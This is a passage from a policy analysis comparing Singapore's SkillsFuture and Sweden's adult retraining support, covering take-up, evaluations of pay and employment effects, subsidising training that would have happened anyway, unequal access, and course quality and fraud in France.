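More than half of eligible Singaporeans aged 30 to 75 have used the basic credit since it began in 2015 (SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026)). People Matters' *Inside Singapore more workers upskilling proves SkillsFuture ROI* puts the share at 43% among people in their fifties, 32% among those in their sixties and 17% among those aged 25 to 29. The most popular subjects in 2025 were information and communications, food and beverages, and security, and some learners bought Coursera subscriptions. Use of the credit rose in December 2025, just before an earlier top-up expired, so the deadline evidently prompted people who had not been moved to train by the fear of losing a job.

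Much of the training is for people who are staying with their current employers. Employers sent about 247,000 of the 606,000 people who took courses with the agency's support in 2025.

Far fewer people have used the support meant for a change of career. By the end of June 2026, about 80,000 had used the S$4,000 credit and just over 11,000 had received the allowance. People Matters put the number eligible for the credit at 2.1 million, so fewer than 4% had used it after two years. In the first year, users claimed an average of about S$670 each, a sixth of the credit, though with a 90% subsidy that is enough to pay for a S$6,700 course.

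A 45-year-old with 20 years in one office easily meets Sweden's work requirement, but someone who came to the country five years ago, or who has spent long periods out of work, does not. In a survey by the employers' federation, working people knew more about the support than before and viewed it favourably (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Omställningsindikatorn* (2025)).

### Effects on pay and employment

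Singapore's government has published three useful studies, none of them a randomised trial. *Returns To Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training* (Teo and Wen, 2018) covers vocational courses, from single modules to full qualifications. *Impact of Academic Continuing Education and Training Post-Diploma Programme* (Khoo and Yuen, 2024) covers advanced courses at polytechnics, which people mostly take part time. *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme* (Zhang and Ng, 2024) covers about 17,900 people whom employers hired and then trained between 2017 and 2022.

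| Training | Compared with | Effect on employment | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short vocational modules | Control group | +3.5 points, for people without a job | +0.8% in the next year |
| Full vocational qualifications | Control group | +2.6 points, for people without a job | +5.8% in the next year |
| Polytechnic post-diplomas | Similar people who never enrolled | +3.0 to 8.3 points | +4.6% to 10.8% |
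| Career Conversion Programme | Similar workers; for employment, similar workers who had also just started a job | +3.9 points | +5.8% to 6.5% in the four years after the year of hiring |

The first two employment effects are close to the average of two to three points in American trials. Oddly, a short module helped people without jobs slightly more than a full qualification did, but the gap may be due to chance.

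The post-diploma results look stronger, and the Singapore Ministry of Education's *Measuring Employment Outcomes of Part-time, Mature-entry and SkillsFuture-funded Students* (2026) cites them as evidence of what part-time study achieves. But they cover only people who finished, and most of the students were not displaced workers. In the 2019 intake, the average age was 32 and 89% had a job. Only 5% of that intake took the diploma designed for a change of field, and the share never exceeded 14%. Most of the others were deepening skills they already had.

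The timing of the gains also casts doubt on whether the courses caused them. Students earned 6.8% to 16.8% more than the control group while they were still on the course, a larger advantage than they had after graduating. Some may have used new skills straight away, but they did not yet have the qualification to show employers. A more likely explanation is that people enrol when their careers are already going well. Khoo and Yuen checked that the two groups' pay had followed similar trends beforehand, and dropped two intakes where it had not. This check would not detect anyone who was promoted and enrolled in the same year.

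Zhang and Ng's study comes closest to measuring redeployment, because everyone in it had moved to a new employer and was training for what the government calls a growth role. Pay rose by 8.8% for workers aged 40 and over and by 5.7% for younger ones. The salary subsidy lasts three to 24 months, so it can't by itself explain a gain that was still there in the fourth year.

These findings also call for caution. Zhang and Ng left out anyone who had worked at the new firm for less than three months, which removes the placements that failed fastest. Employers chose whom to hire, possibly for qualities that the records don't show. The study also doesn't record whether people changed occupation, and Zhang and Ng work for the Ministry of Manpower, which is responsible for the programme.

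The Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026) reports that about nine in ten participants stay employed for at least 24 months. In Zhang and Ng's data, the rate was 90.3% for participants and 86.6% for a control group of similar people who had started new jobs without the programme, so most participants would have kept working anyway.

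The Career Transition Programmes, which train people before they look for a job, have no such comparison. Of 15,000 people who completed one between June 2022 and June 2025, 51% found a new role or job within six months. The rate was 55% among nearly 4,300 who had been unemployed, but 44% among 8,000 who trained in information and communications technology, according to the Singapore Ministry of Education's *Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (2026). These figures imply a rate of nearly 60% in other fields, though they cover slightly different periods. The government has not tracked the technology trainees' pay because, it says, many things can affect it, a problem that a control group would deal with.

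If the 45-year-old on S$4,800 a month studied full time for a year and her pay then rose by 5.8%, she would earn about S$280 more a month and need more than eight and a half years to make up her S$28,800 shortfall. In the Career Conversion Programme she would earn a salary throughout, but she would first have to find an employer willing to take her. The public cost could be similar, since 90% of her salary for six months is about S$26,000.

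Sweden has nothing comparable yet, and Hjortsberg thinks it is too early to draw conclusions about long-term effects. *Insatser som leder till jobb*, a review by the Swedish employment service Arbetsförmedlingen, found that most evaluations of labour market training show benefits for participants. Those findings are a poor guide to the effects of the study support, because the training is for jobseekers, while many people who get the support could have stayed at work. Denmark's degrees for injured workers are an equally poor guide, because those workers could not return to their trades.

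### Paying for training that would have happened anyway

*Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet* (2024), from the Swedish research institute SNS, argues that the support should go mainly to people who can't afford to study on ordinary student aid, and should lead them to study when they otherwise wouldn't. The government presents the scheme as an addition to ordinary student aid that makes study affordable for adults. That argument is reasonable for a 45-year-old with a mortgage, who probably couldn't live on a student's budget, but it doesn't show how many recipients are in her position.

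The delays made the problem worse because, before 2025, applicants often had to start their courses without knowing whether they would get the grant. People with savings or a working partner could take that risk, and many of them could presumably have studied without help. Those who needed the money had to wait or give up their places. This is one reason to agree with Hjortsberg that a fair evaluation should come only after CSN's processing has settled down and applicants can get a decision before their courses start.

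In Singapore, the number of people taking Career Transition Programmes rose from about 1,500 to 8,500 in the first year of the S$4,000 credit. Some of this increase must be new training, though the government had also been adding courses. The number of mid-career people taking any course likely to improve their job prospects grew more slowly, from 112,000 in 2024 to 123,000 in 2025.

The government's main defence is that it concentrates help on people over 40, for whom study costs most. It has also refused to extend the allowance to master's degrees, partly to avoid encouraging people to collect qualifications that few jobs require. In May 2026 the education ministry added that pay and employment figures leave out part of the benefit, since training may have helped workers at risk of displacement to keep their jobs. This could well be true, and researchers could test it with the employment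 records that Khoo and Yuen used, by checking whether trained workers lost their jobs less often than similar untrained ones.

### Unequal take-up

Training accounts tend to favour people who have already done well in education, because they know what to study and their employers value training. Among Singapore's 2019 post-diploma students, 47% already had a degree, compared with 32% of people who didn't enrol. The students were also 12 years younger on average, and those with jobs had median pay of S$4,500 a month, against S$3,500. Some of this gap comes from the entry requirements, since the courses are meant for people with a diploma or degree.

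Equal access to courses might not produce equal gains. A study by Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning (2025) concludes that structured training by itself does not significantly increase pay. It also concludes that the value of training depends on workers' education and on whether their job requires the skills. A cleaner who learns data analysis, for example, may have no chance to use it at work.

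Singapore has responded by paying low earners more. From March 2026, people aged 30 and over who earn up to S$3,000 a month can receive as much as S$18,000 a year during long courses (Ministry of Manpower, *Launch of Workfare Skills Support (Level Up)*, 2026). The maximum replaces half the pay of someone earning S$3,000 a month, the same share that better-paid workers over 40 receive, but low earners can get it ten years earlier. The Swedish scheme also replaces a high share of low earners' pay, provided they have worked long enough to qualify.

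### Poor courses and fraud

France gives individuals more freedom than either country to spend the money as they like. Its personal training account adds €500 a year for most workers, up to €5,000. Since 2019, holders have been able to book courses through a phone app without asking an employer or a caseworker. Fraudsters soon began calling and texting them, and talked them into sham courses or obtained their login details and emptied the accounts. Tracfin, the French unit that investigates money laundering, identified about €43 million in suspected fraud in 2021. Parliament banned unsolicited selling of these courses in December 2022. Since May 2024, most users have had to pay a fixed contribution, initially €100, though jobseekers are exempt. The fee discourages people from taking worthless courses, but it also deters the low-paid workers who already train least.

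Even a legitimate course may be useless to the person who takes it. Chua Yeow Hwee describes a marketing executive choosing between courses in prompt engineering, digital advertising and data analytics, with no way of knowing which would help him get hired (*There are many SkillsFuture courses out there*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chua argues that firms can judge this better because they know how they will use the skills, but have little reason to train people for jobs elsewhere.

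Singapore publishes learners' ratings of each course. In 2025, 73% of those surveyed said their training had improved their work to a large or very large extent. Learners can use the ratings to avoid a bad teacher, but they can't tell what they would be earning if they had not enrolled. In January 2026, the government announced rules that make it harder for courses to get and keep approval. The rules affect about 9,500 courses from 500 providers, according to AcademicJobs' *The Latest Updates on SkillsFuture Funding Reforms* (2026). The government also uses placement rates to decide which Career Transition Programmes to keep funding. As with America's new short-course grants, this gives providers a reason to recruit people who would soon find work without the training.

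### Whether continuous retraining redeploys workers

So far the two schemes show that people will train when someone else pays, and will apply in large numbers when the payment replaces most of their wages. They don't show that workers who repeatedly retrain move into lasting jobs in new occupations, and neither scheme really pays for repeated changes of occupation. Adults can repeatedly use only the subsidies for short courses, and Singapore's short modules raised pay by less than 1%. Income support for changing occupation runs out after 24 months in Singapore and 44 weeks in Sweden, which is enough for about one change.

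The evidence for that single change is better, at least when an employer has committed to the worker in advance. Singapore recently merged two existing bodies to put its training and job-placement programmes under one agency, as Singapore Budget's *Building A Resilient & Skilled Workforce* announced. The merger could make it easier to connect displaced workers with an employer before they start classroom training.

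Singaporeans become eligible for the larger credit at 40, but comparing people just below and just above that age is unlikely to show whether it raises pay, because fewer than 4% of those eligible have used it. If the credit caused 3% of 40-year-olds to take courses that raised their pay by 5.8%, average pay at that age would rise by less than 0.2%, too little to distinguish from other influences on wages. Sweden has had a better opportunity to measure the effect of its grants. CSN received about five applications for every grant in the first year, so it could have drawn lots among the qualified applicants and later used official records to compare the pay and occupations of winners and losers. It could still do so in any year when it can't fund every qualified applicant.
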